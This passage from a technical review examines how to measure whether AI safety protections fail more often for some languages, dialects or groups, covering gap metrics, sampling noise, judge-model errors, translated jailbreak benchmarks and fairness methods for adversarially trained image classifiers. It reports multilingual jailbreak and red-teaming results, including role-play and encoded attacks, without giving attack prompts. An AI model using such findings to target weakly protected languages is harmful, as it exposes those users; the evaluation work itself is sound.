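The rewritten prompts are a weaker part of the evidence because no native speakers checked them. On the same similarity measure, the harmless Chicano prompts scored 0.61 against their originals, while two different standard prompts on the same subject scored 0.56. The rewriting may therefore have changed more than the dialect, although translating the prompts back into standard English showed little change in meaning. The 43.8 per cent figure needs to be tested with prompts written by Chicano English speakers.

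Filters can also affect a dialect before a chatbot's safety training begins. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that the filters developers use to clean pretraining text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up less than 0.2 per cent of the documents in major datasets. Wrongly removing this text leaves the model with less of the dialect to learn from, though it doesn't block anyone's question. The paper also cites a finding that reward models are about 4 per cent less accurate on African American English.

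## How to measure the gap and what can distort it

Two researchers with the same test results can disagree about which of two models treats groups more equally because they summarise the gap differently. They can also both report a gap that doesn't exist if the test works less well for some groups.

### Measures that can disagree

Suppose an audit finds a failure rate f for each of K groups, where f is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely, and m is the average of the group rates. In an invented example with four groups, model A fails on 2, 10, 10 and 18 per cent of these prompts, and model B on 14, 14, 28 and 28 per cent.

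| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | max f − min f | 16 points | 14 points | B |
| Ratio of failure rates | max f ÷ min f | 9 | 2 | B |
| Worst-group failure rate | max f | 18% | 28% | A |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(f − m)² ÷ K) | 5.7 points | 7.0 points | A |

Model A is safer for all four groups, yet two of the four measures favour model B.

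The largest difference between groups leaves out every group between the extremes, and it can shrink because the best-protected group got worse. The ratio becomes unstable when the lowest failure rate is near zero, since a single extra unsafe answer may halve it. The ratio also depends on whether the researcher uses failure rates or defence rates, and it is 1.2 for both models with defence rates. Worst-group performance gives the result for the least-protected group but not whether other groups are better protected. The standard deviation uses every group, but unusually good protection for one group raises it just as much as unusually poor protection.

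Attacks vary in strength, so some researchers combine results over a range of strengths. For a group s, Richards and colleagues calculated the area under the accuracy curve:

A(s) = ∫ accuracy of s at attack strength ε dε, from ε_min to ε_max

For defences that reject suspicious recordings, they replaced accuracy with the false rejection rate and attack strength with the rejection threshold. Two groups can have the same area under the curve even when their results differ widely at a particular attack strength. For example, a group whose accuracy falls steadily from 90 to 10 per cent has the same area as one that stays at 50 per cent throughout.

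Nanda and colleagues calculated a similar area from the share of each group's pictures that withstand changes of each size, and compared the group with the rest:

relative gap = (area for the group − area for the rest) ÷ area for the rest

A value of −0.2 means that the group's area is 20 per cent smaller. This area equals the group's average distance from the boundary, with misclassified pictures counted as zero. A few pictures far from the boundary can therefore offset many that are easy to attack.

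### A score for each class without attacks

Strong attacks take a lot of computation. *GF-Score*, which Arya Shah, Kaveri Visavadiya and Manisha Padala released in April 2026, estimates the robustness of each image class from the classifier's confidence instead. It extends *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which gives one figure for the whole classifier. An image generator produces pictures of known classes, and each picture x gets the score

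g(x) = √(π/2) × max(confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in another class, 0)

If a classifier gives a picture of a car 0.7 for "car" and 0.2 for "truck", the score is 1.25 times the difference of 0.5, or about 0.63. A misclassified picture scores zero. *GF-Score* averages these scores within each class, then reports the largest difference between class averages, the worst class and a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

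Li and colleagues present the average score as a certificate. According to their theorem, the smallest changes that would flip the classifier's answers are, on average, at least as large as this score. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Even if the theorem holds, it covers only the average over generated pictures. A class with a score of 0.3 could have half its pictures at 0.6 and half at zero, so the certificate guarantees nothing about a particular user's photograph.

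There is also reason to doubt the theorem. A setting called temperature makes a classifier's confidences more or less extreme without changing its answers. For one ImageNet classifier, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the score from 0.545 to 0.800, although the classifier remained exactly as easy to fool. Lowering it further would push the score of every correctly classified picture towards the maximum of 1.25, including pictures that the classifier would get wrong after a tiny change. The proof takes a result about changes to the random numbers that enter the generator and wrongly applies it to changes in the finished picture, which is what an attacker alters.

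Of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks in the study, Wu2020 had the smallest difference between classes (0.11) and Augustin2020 the largest (0.43). Yet even Augustin2020's worst class scored higher (0.22) than Wu2020's best (0.16). Much of the difference in the two networks' scores probably reflects confidence rather than robustness, because they classified similar shares of pictures correctly in actual attacks (72.9 and 73.7 per cent).

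The scores are still useful for a quick first check, and a developer could use them to decide which classes to attack first. After the researchers tuned the temperature, the networks' ranking by score was close to their ranking under attack (a correlation of 0.87). Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 networks, which fits the attack results from other studies. Small differences need caution because the study's error bound for the largest difference is about 0.14 with 1,000 pictures per class, which is more than Wu2020's gap.

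### Gaps that come from chance

Suppose a model fails for exactly 10 per cent of prompts in each of 16 groups, and an auditor tests each group with 100 prompts. The measured rates will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 3 points

Among 16 groups, the highest and lowest results are typically about 3.5 standard deviations apart by chance, so the audit would show a best-to-worst gap of about 11 points. With 2,000 prompts per group, the gap would still be about 2.4 points. Two groups with 100 prompts each would differ by only 3.4 points on average, so dividing the same users into more groups can make a model look less fair.

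Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common measures of group differences are too high on average for this reason. Their remedy applies to the variance. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the basic correction:

corrected variance = max(0, observed variance − average sampling variance)

If the 16 measured rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the observed variance would be 25. Subtracting the sampling variance of 9 leaves a variance of 16, or a standard deviation of 4 points. On one real dataset, Lum and colleagues found that differences that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction. According to the workshop report, an exaggerated gap can lead developers to make needless adjustments that worsen the model for everyone.

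The largest difference between groups has no equally simple correction, but an auditor can shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a gap appears by chance.

Pooling results across models reduces noise but can hide where a difference comes from. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports a clear association between language and type of answer when results from all its models are pooled, but no significant language effect in any single model. The answer types were harmful, harmless and unrelated, so the pooled association may partly reflect models misunderstanding prompts rather than weaker safeguards.

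### Judges that make more mistakes in some languages

Most recent audits use a language model to judge the answers. Let p be the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and c the share of safe answers that it clears. The audit will then report

r = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Suppose 10 per cent of answers are unsafe in each of two languages. In the first, the judge catches 95 per cent of unsafe answers and clears 98 per cent of safe ones, so the reported unsafe rate is 11.3 per cent. In the second, it catches 80 per cent of unsafe answers and clears 90 per cent of safe ones, so the reported rate is 17 per cent. The audit shows a gap of almost 6 points even though the true rates are equal. The second language looks less safe, although the judge misses more unsafe answers in it, because most answers are safe and the false alarms outnumber the misses.

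*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for these errors with a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Rearranging the formula gives

p = (r + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

With each language's correct values of s and c, this recovers 10 per cent in both. But if the auditor uses the first language's values for both, the results are 10 and 16.1 per cent, and the false gap grows slightly, from 5.7 to 6.1 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that researchers comparing models need to justify using one set of error rates for all of them, and that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining error can rank the wrong one first.

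Judges' accuracy varies by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test in which government AI institutes compared a judge model with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, but on no more than 5 per cent in four other languages. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The institutes based their safety results on the human labels, which put every language within about 10 to 15 points of English. The judge's errors in Japanese or Telugu could therefore have been as large as the gap under study.

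Comparing the judge's total with the human total is a weaker check than comparing their verdicts on each answer. A judge that wrongly flags ten answers and misses ten others would still match the human total. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the judge's and people's attack success rates differed by 5 points in Hindi, 7 in Marathi and 8 in Bengali, with 100 answers per language.

### The Resilience Gap

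MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, published its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, both as plain text and rewritten as jailbreaks. They report results by system and type of harm, not by language or user group, but their main measure could apply to groups too:

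Resilience Gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate without an attack

The table shows four of the eleven types of harm (rates in per cent, gaps in points).

| Type of harm | Without an attack | Under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
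| All eleven types | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

Violent crimes had the largest Resilience Gap, yet the systems handled these requests more safely than those about intellectual property, both with and without an attack. Under attack, the rates of unsafe responses for all eleven types were within 8 points of each other. The gaps varied much more, mainly because the baseline rates, measured without an attack, varied. A low baseline leaves more room for the rate to rise, so a group with excellent protection from plain requests can look the most fragile. Reports of the Resilience Gap therefore need to include both rates. The Resilience Gap also compares one model with and without an attack, so it doesn't measure an added gap, which requires comparing models with and without safety training.

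The choice of requests lowered the baseline rates of unsafe answers, because Maple and colleagues first kept requests that at least two of twelve systems had answered unsafely, then favoured those that most systems had handled safely. The baselines also rest on few answers. The rate of 1.56 per cent for violent crimes comes from three unsafe answers out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight systems).

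The benchmark's automatic judge also makes errors. On answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. At that false alarm rate, it would flag about 37.9 per cent of answers even from a perfectly safe system, but the reported unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65 per cent. The judge must therefore have had different error rates in the main test, so the published ones can't be used to correct its results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

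### Prompts that a model can't follow

Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have recognised and refused the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. Maple and colleagues can't tell which, and note that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Encoded requests produced far fewer unsafe answers than role play, possibly because some systems couldn't decode them.

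An unfamiliar language can have the same effect. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports results for Llama 3 8B in ten languages. In Swahili, GPT-4o judged 129 answers unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid; in English, it judged none invalid. The Swahili unsafe rate is 41 per cent of all answers but 59 per cent of the valid ones. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, counted only 71 invalid answers, so the number of answers to exclude is also uncertain. An audit should report all three categories. Harmless requests in the same language can show whether the model understands it well enough for a refusal to be meaningful.

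Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case in which a model appears safer in a language other than English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were least safe in English. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok, so the researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages. They found misunderstanding in only 2.2 per cent of cases, and Grok's unsafe rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in any low-resource language. The researchers ran each model with several settings for randomness, so the 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 separate models.

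### Translated and native prompts

Translation can change how harmful a request is. In MultiJail, a widely used set of translated prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found problems in 11 per cent. Some prompts were harmless even before translation, such as one asking how to protect a credit card from criminals.

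To separate translation problems from weak safeguards, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from educational testing:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns the result into a probability. The parameter θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for a particular language. The parameter β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the other language, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

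Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 most extreme values belonged to severely mistranslated prompts. Models may have looked unsafe on these because they answered a question that the mistranslation had made harmless. The method would not detect a translator weakening every prompt in a language by the same amount, because the effect would be included in γ, the language's general difficulty.

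Even an accurate translation of a prompt may no longer test the same harm. Vij and colleagues describe a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that no longer worked as a test for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the poem is out of copyright. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), Shukla, Sharma and colleagues found that some harms survive translation almost unchanged while others are distorted or disappear. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) points out that translation models may also refuse a harmful prompt or change its meaning because of their own safety training.

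An auditor can catch many of these errors by combining checks, as Yoon and colleagues did. They scored every translation automatically, asked native speakers to rate 50 prompts per language, and translated text back to see whether the results held.

These checks cover only the harms in the English set. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers 25 types of harm specific to each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. But if a native prompt, one first written in the local language, has no English counterpart, a higher failure rate may only mean that the prompt is harder. A sound test therefore needs matched translations to measure the gap and native prompts to find dangers that translation misses. Translating some native prompts into English would also show whether the gap depends on the prompts' original language.

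### The parts of a sound audit

An audit of protective training starts with the added gap, which takes a matched pair of models, one with the training and one without. For groups A and C, the calculation is

added gap = (A after − C after) − (A before − C before)

The change in the gap combines four measured rates, so it has more random error than any one of them. In the invented example in the first section, the training added 30 points to the gap, with 100 prompts per group. If each rate came from a separate sample, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 12 to 48 points. With 2,000 prompts per group, it would run from about 26 to 34. Using the same prompts before and after training, and comparing results prompt by prompt, can narrow the interval further. Each group's rate needs an interval too. A group with no failures in 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about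 3 per cent.

The auditor should test every group with harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. Unsafe answers and false refusals should be reported separately for each group, since closing one gap can open another, as happened with the income predictions. If answers also differ in quality, a comparison such as Safety Cost can show differences that refusal counts leave out.

People who use each group's language or dialect should label a random sample of answers from that group, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. The sample needs enough unsafe answers to estimate how many the judge catches. With 50, an estimate of 90 per cent is accurate only to within about 8 points. The auditor should choose the groups and the main measure before seeing any results, then publish the counts for every group so that others can calculate other measures.

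## Remedies tested on image classifiers

Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to spread the protection that adversarial training provides more evenly over image classes. Most give weak classes more weight during training or change the attacks used on each class. On CIFAR-10, the better methods raise accuracy under a strong attack from about 23 per cent to about 30 per cent in the weakest class, with little change in the average. Part of that gain usually comes at the expense of accuracy in the other classes.

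### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL) in the same paper that compared cats with cars. FRL looks for the lowest average robust error at which no class's standard error or boundary error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points. It starts from a network that has already had adversarial training and repeats three steps:

1. Measure each class's standard and boundary error on held-out pictures, 300 per class.
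2. Raise the weight of every class whose error exceeds the average by more than the tolerance.
3. Train the network further with the new weights.

Each class i has a weight φ for its standard error and another for its boundary error. Both follow the same rule, where τ is the tolerance and α controls the speed:

new φ_i = φ_i + α × (error of class i − average error − τ)

Suppose that cats have a standard error of 33.8 per cent, the average is 15.5 per cent and the tolerance is 5 points. The limit is then 20.5 per cent, and cats are 13.3 points over it. With α at 0.05, their weight rises by 0.05 × 0.133, or about 0.007. It rises again in every round until cats are within the limit.

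A second version of FRL enlarges a class's training budget instead of raising the weight on its boundary error:

new ε_i = ε_i × exp(α × (boundary error of class i − τ))

The rule as printed doesn't subtract the average. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would enlarge the budget of every CIFAR-10 class, since all have boundary errors above 28 per cent. The omission may be a misprint, because the text describes a change for particular classes. Xu and colleagues capped the budget at 16 steps per pixel, twice the budget of the test attack.

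The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a tolerance of 5 points. All figures are error rates in per cent, and "worst" means the class with the highest rate, which may differ between columns.

| Training | Average standard | Worst standard | Worst boundary | Average robust | Worst robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| FRL, reweighting | 16.0 | 22.5 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
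| FRL, larger budgets | 16.9 | 24.9 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, both | 17.0 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

Reweighting lowered the worst robust error by 9.4 points but raised the average by 1.2, so robust error in the other nine classes must have risen by more than 2 points on average. Combining the two changes lowered the worst robust error by 13.2 points and the average by 3.7, but raised average standard error by 1.5 points. On the photographs of house numbers, the combined version lowered both average standard error, from 9.4 to 7.7 per cent, and the worst robust error, from 73.7 to 64.0 per cent.

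Reweighting reduced the worst boundary error by less than 2 points. In the two-Gaussian example from the second section, doubling the weight of the spread-out class makes the two robust errors equal by moving the cut-off from −0.08 to −0.50, but a deep network can respond in other ways. When Xu and colleagues multiplied the weight on the boundary error of deer by up to 4.5, that error fell, but the standard error on deer rose. Training can reduce boundary error without protecting anyone if the network misclassifies the vulnerable pictures even before they are attacked. Enlarging the budget for deer by up to 2.5 times lowered boundary error without raising standard error.

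Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) reran the combined version of FRL in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* and found a much smaller benefit. The worst robust error fell from 81.2 to 76.2 per cent with a tolerance of 7 points, and only to 80.6 per cent with a tolerance of 5. Xu and colleagues had reported about 70 per cent for both. Sun and colleagues were comparing FRL with their own method and may have tuned FRL less carefully, but such dependence on tuning also makes FRL harder to rely on.

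### Eight methods under one attack

Later papers use different networks and attacks, so their main results are hard to compare. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested eight methods the same way in *TRIX*. They built each fairness method on TRADES, trained it with five random seeds and attacked it with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD, the usual many-step attack.

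The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the average change in the other nine classes, in percentage points, assuming the same class stays weakest.

| Method | Average, no attack | Weakest class, no attack | Average, attacked | Weakest class, attacked | Other nine classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.2 | 66.2 | 49.7 | 23.1 | – |
| FRL | 82.9 | 71.9 | 45.3 | 26.7 | −5.3 |
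| BAT | 86.9 | 73.4 | 46.0 | 18.5 | −3.6 |
| WAT | 80.0 | 70.2 | 46.2 | 28.8 | −4.6 |
| CFA | 79.7 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 26.9 | +0.8 |
| FAIR-TAT | 79.5 | 68.0 | 50.3 | 28.1 | +0.1 |
| DAFA | 81.9 | 67.9 | 49.5 | 30.2 | −1.1 |
| TRIX | 82.7 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 32.7 | −1.8 |

Every method except BAT improved accuracy on the weakest class under attack. FRL and WAT raised it by 4 to 6 points but lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by about 5 points each, so much of the reduction in the gap came from making strong classes worse. DAFA and TRIX raised accuracy on the weakest class by 7 to 10 points and lowered it on the others by 1 or 2. CFA and FAIR-TAT did not reduce average accuracy under attack, but they reduced average accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 2.5 points.

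TRIX did best in a test that its own developers ran. It led DAFA by 2.5 points here but by only 0.7 points on a closely related network, where each method's results varied by about a point. The evidence that both methods improve on TRADES is much stronger than the evidence that TRIX improves on DAFA.

### A different attack strength for each class

FRL gives weak classes a larger training budget. *CFA* (2023) does the opposite, with the rule

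ε_k = (λ + r_k) × ε

where r_k is the robust accuracy of class k and λ is a constant. If λ were 0.5 and the normal budget 8 steps, a class with a robust accuracy of 20 per cent would train against changes of 5.6 steps, and one at 70 per cent against changes of 9.6.

Oddly, strengthening the training attack on an easily attacked class, as FRL does, and weakening it, as CFA does, both seem to help. The two-Gaussian example supports FRL. Raising the spread-out class's training budget from 0.5 to 1 moves the cut-off to −0.18 and lowers that class's robust error from 21.5 to 20.0 per cent. Removing the training attack on that class moves the cut-off to 0.03 and raises the error to 23.2 per cent. CFA's benefit must therefore come from something the example leaves out. Sun and colleagues suggest that networks have trouble fitting heavily altered pictures of easily attacked classes, in which case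 a weaker attack leaves them more to learn from.

CFA also averages the network's parameters during training. In a PGD test in *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024), ordinary parameter averaging alone produced about half of CFA's improvement in robust accuracy for the weakest class. That accuracy was 19.6 per cent with plain adversarial training, 21.3 with ordinary averaging and 22.8 with the whole of CFA.

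BAT, from Sun and colleagues, sets the attack strength separately for each picture. The attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture, and training uses the last version that the network classified correctly and the first that it got wrong. The attack therefore makes smaller changes to pictures from easily attacked classes, as in CFA.

TRIX trains weak classes against attacks that push a picture towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and strong classes against attacks that push towards a wrong class chosen at random, which is harder and so makes the attack weaker. Most of TRIX's improvement comes from the class weights and budgets it adds to these mixed attacks, which are similar to DAFA's. Against PGD, accuracy on the weakest class was 26.8 per cent with TRADES, 28.2 with mixed attacks alone, 36.5 with DAFA and 38.9 with full TRIX.

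### The wrong answer that an attack aims at

An ordinary attack on a cat picture usually makes the classifier mistake it for a similar class, such as dog. Attacked pictures are rarely mistaken for a distinctive class, so training does little to keep pictures of other classes from crossing the boundary into it. Medi and colleagues argue that this boundary then moves away from the distinctive class, which makes that class even more robust and makes classes that resemble each other less robust.

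BAT addresses this with a loss term that rewards spreading the network's confidence evenly across classes for pictures close to the boundary. When Sun and colleagues removed the term, the worst robust error rose from 70.3 to 73.9 per cent.

FAIR-TAT chooses the attack's target directly. It calculates what share of all the network's mistakes end in each class:

share for class c = pictures wrongly labelled c ÷ all wrongly labelled pictures

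Training then aims attacks more often at the classes with the highest shares. On CIFAR-10, these include cats and planes. Planes are fairly robust themselves, but the model often mistakes other images for planes. A method based only on each class's own accuracy would miss this problem.

FAIR-TAT improves accuracy on the weakest class more for ordinary images than for attacked ones. Added to TRADES, it raised that class's accuracy from 62.9 to 68.1 per cent without an attack and from 24.3 to 26.2 per cent under a PGD attack, while average accuracy under attack fell from 53.1 to 51.9 per cent. Added to plain adversarial training, it raised the weakest class's accuracy from 67.3 to 73.7 per cent without an attack, but only from 19.6 to 19.7 per cent under PGD.

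### Weights that depend on similar classes

DAFA uses the finding by Lee and colleagues that a class is hard to protect when it lies close to others. It shifts emphasis from a stronger class to a weaker one that resembles it. TRIX has a version of these weights that shows how this works. Let S(c, j) be the average probability that the network gives to class j on pictures of class c. Every class starts with a weight of 1. If the network is less sure of class c than of class j, then

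weight moved from j to c = λ × S(c, j) × S(j, j)

Suppose the network gives cat pictures a 20 per cent chance of being dogs, and dog pictures a 60 per cent chance. With λ at 1, the dog class loses 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 of weight to the cat class. If cat pictures get a 1 per cent chance of being trucks, and truck pictures an 80 per cent chance, the truck class loses only 0.008. The weights multiply both a class's loss and its training budget. Lee and colleagues found that changing either one alone helped the weakest class.

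This explains how DAFA can help the weakest class while hardly changing the average. Taking weight from trucks would barely move the boundary between cats and dogs. But because DAFA takes weight from similar classes instead, the losses fall mostly on a few classes and may not be apparent from an average that drops by 0.3 points, so someone who needs the classifier to recognise dogs should check the result for dogs.

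### Training for the worst class or the worst mixture

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, replace the average in the training objective with a maximum over classes:

min over θ of max over k of R_k(θ)

R_k is the average loss of class k under attack. Training on only the worst class in each round could make the network swing between classes, so they use the Hedge algorithm, which sets weights from the whole history:

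w_k is proportional to exp(η × total loss of class k on held-out pictures so far)

If η is 0.1 and the total for cats is 10 higher than for cars, cats get e (about 2.7) times as much weight as cars. Li and Liu also treat the plain average as an extra class, so it keeps some weight.

Setting class weights by hand is difficult. Raising one weak class's share of the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 improved worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1 per cent and lowered the average by only 0.09 per cent. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered both worst-class accuracy and the average, presumably because a different class had become the worst.

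The theorem for WAT bounds the worst class's loss after choosing the best training round separately for each class. Cats may do best in round 60 and deer in round 80, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any single network protects both. Under AutoAttack, WAT raised accuracy on the weakest class from 23.1 to 28.8 per cent and lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points.

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) introduced FAAL, which trains a network for the worst-case mixture of classes. After the attack has altered a batch of pictures, FAAL finds the class weights that maximize the loss, within a limit on how far the mixture can shift, and trains the network with those weights. This adds a maximization over classes to the usual min-max objective, which already maximizes over changes to each picture. Under AutoAttack, FAAL had better worst-class accuracy than CFA and WAT and lost less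 average robustness.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* criticises most earlier methods for setting class weights by rules of thumb. Its method, CODA (2025), optimises the weights and the network's parameters together. This avoids tuning the weights by hand, but a developer still has to decide how much average accuracy to give up for the weakest class.

### Whether the gains survive a stronger attack

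These methods mostly train against PGD, and a network can do well against PGD because the search misses attacks that would work. In Sun and colleagues' own PGD test, BAT lowered the worst-class robust error from 81.2 to 70.3 per cent and also improved the average. Under AutoAttack in the TRIX comparison, BAT did worse than TRADES on the weakest class. The evenly spread confidence that BAT encourages might make PGD's search fail, but the choice of attack can't fully explain the conflicting results, because BAT also did worse than TRADES in FAIR-TAT's PGD test, with 22.1 per cent accuracy on the weakest class against 24.3.

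DAFA and TRIX retained more of their gains under a stronger attack, about three-quarters. For the weakest class, DAFA gained 9.7 points over TRADES under PGD and 7.1 under the stronger AutoAttack, while TRIX gained 12.1 and 9.5.

*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a remedy for developers who have a robust network but not the pictures used to train it. A generator produces artificial pictures, and a smaller network learns from them to imitate the robust one. FERD produces more pictures of weak classes, raising the weakest class's share from 10 per cent to 31. In one small network, the weakest class's accuracy under PGD was 36.7 per cent, compared with 34.0 for the best comparable earlier method. Under AutoAttack, it was 20.1 per cent, compared with 13.7. The gain was larger under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack, but accuracy was little more than half of that under PGD.

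In a second small network, the extra pictures of weak classes raised accuracy on the weakest class under PGD attack from 34.6 to 38.6 per cent and lowered average accuracy on unaltered pictures by 0.6 points. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) also has one network learn from another, but varies how confident the training labels are for each class.

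Some of the reported gains are too small to matter. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test pictures per class, TRIX raised the weakest class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.5 to 2.9 per cent, which is one or two more pictures. Li and Liu's measure can make such gains look large because it adds the relative change in worst-class accuracy to the relative change in average accuracy. TRIX scored 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, although its worst-class gain on CIFAR-10 was almost seven times as large in percentage points.

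A method's results can also vary between papers by nearly as much as its reported gain. In its own paper, FAIR-TAT with TRADES reached 26.2 per cent accuracy on the weakest class under PGD. The TRIX paper reports 27.7 per cent for the same method and kind of network under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger attack and can't raise a network's accuracy, so the two papers must have trained or tested the method differently. Their results differ by 1.5 points, while the gain FAIR-TAT first reported was 1.9 points.

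### Held-out data and retraining

FRL and WAT need held-out pictures with class labels to find the weak classes. FRL's 300 pictures per class are 6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data but would be 60 per cent of CIFAR-100's. With 300 pictures, an error rate near 50 per cent has a margin of about 6 points either way, which is more than FRL's 5-point tolerance. FRL reuses the same pictures in every round, so the sampling errors don't average out. TRIX avoids the held-out set by calculating its weights from predictions on the training data, but those predictions can make a class look safer than it will be on new pictures.

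*GF-Score* lists more training methods from 2025 and 2026 and points out that such methods don't audit a classifier already in use. A developer who finds a gap in such a classifier has to retrain it, or at least continue its training.

### When equal accuracy makes attacks easier

In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues found that making a classifier fairer can make it easier to attack. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

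average loss + λ × Σ |loss of group a − average loss|

In the two-Gaussian example, any λ above one third moves the cut-off all the way to −0.67, where the standard errors are equal. Tran and colleagues proved that this cut-off has the smallest average distance to the data of any between the two centres. This puts more inputs within an attacker's reach.

Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that predicted ethnicity from face photographs and had no adversarial training. The penalty made accuracy more even but raised boundary error by up to 9 per cent. When they combined the penalty with adversarial training, a larger training budget improved resistance to attack at every penalty strength. A stronger penalty still brought pictures closer to the boundary, but the researchers estimated that distance from the gap between the network's two highest confidences, which can shrink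 without the boundary moving.

The conflict depends on which errors the developer equalises, as in the two-Gaussian example. The penalty equalises losses on unaltered pictures, whereas FRL also limits differences in boundary error. FRL with larger budgets made both standard and robust errors more even and lowered average robust error. Developers who want equal protection therefore need to target errors under attack, because equalising only accuracy on unaltered pictures can make protection less equal.

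Tran and colleagues propose a different loss to reduce the conflict. Under most losses, a badly misclassified picture can have an enormous loss, so a few such pictures can drag the boundary towards the rest of the data. The ramp loss has a ceiling of 1:

min(1, max(0, 1 − y × f(x)))

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the classifier's score. If the label is +1 and the score is −5, the ceiling cuts the loss from 6 to 1. In their tests, fair networks trained with this loss were less vulnerable than those trained with the usual one. But the formula gives every misclassified picture a loss of exactly 1, however wrong it is, so a small improvement on such a picture does not lower the loss. A weak class has the most misclassified pictures, so it could get the least help from this remedy.

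## Whether the remedies carry over to language models

Researchers using a dataset such as CIFAR-10 have everything the image remedies need. Every picture has a known class, the attack has a numerical limit, the label shows whether the classifier is wrong, and each class has thousands of examples. Developers who want to protect a chatbot's users more evenly have most of this for widely used languages and less of it for groups of people, and they have no numerical limit for attacks made with prompts.

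### Groups that are hard to label

A program can usually recognise the language of a prompt, although dialects and sentences that mix languages are harder. Developers can also label the group a hateful request targets if the request names it, but they often don't know who the user is. Asking users about their religion or disability to protect everyone equally would create a privacy risk for those who answered.

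Image classes also don't overlap, whereas a person belongs to many groups at once. Ten languages and 16 targeted groups make 160 combinations. Measuring a failure rate near 50 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 prompts, so measuring it for every combination would take more than 61,000. Including age or dialect would increase that number.

Some training methods group examples by difficulty, so they don't need group labels. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sorted mathematics problems by how often a model had recently solved them, then gave more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts was 9 to 13 per cent higher than with ordinary training. A program can check a mathematical answer, but people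 disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and the hardest prompts may be the ones with wrong or disputed labels. A difficulty group could also mix Swahili requests with ambiguous English ones, so progress on the group might not help Swahili speakers.

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) used a program to find hidden groups in text while fine-tuning BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. This reduced stereotyped predictions, but BERT doesn't answer requests, so the study couldn't test the method's effect on refusals.

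### Attacks without a common scale

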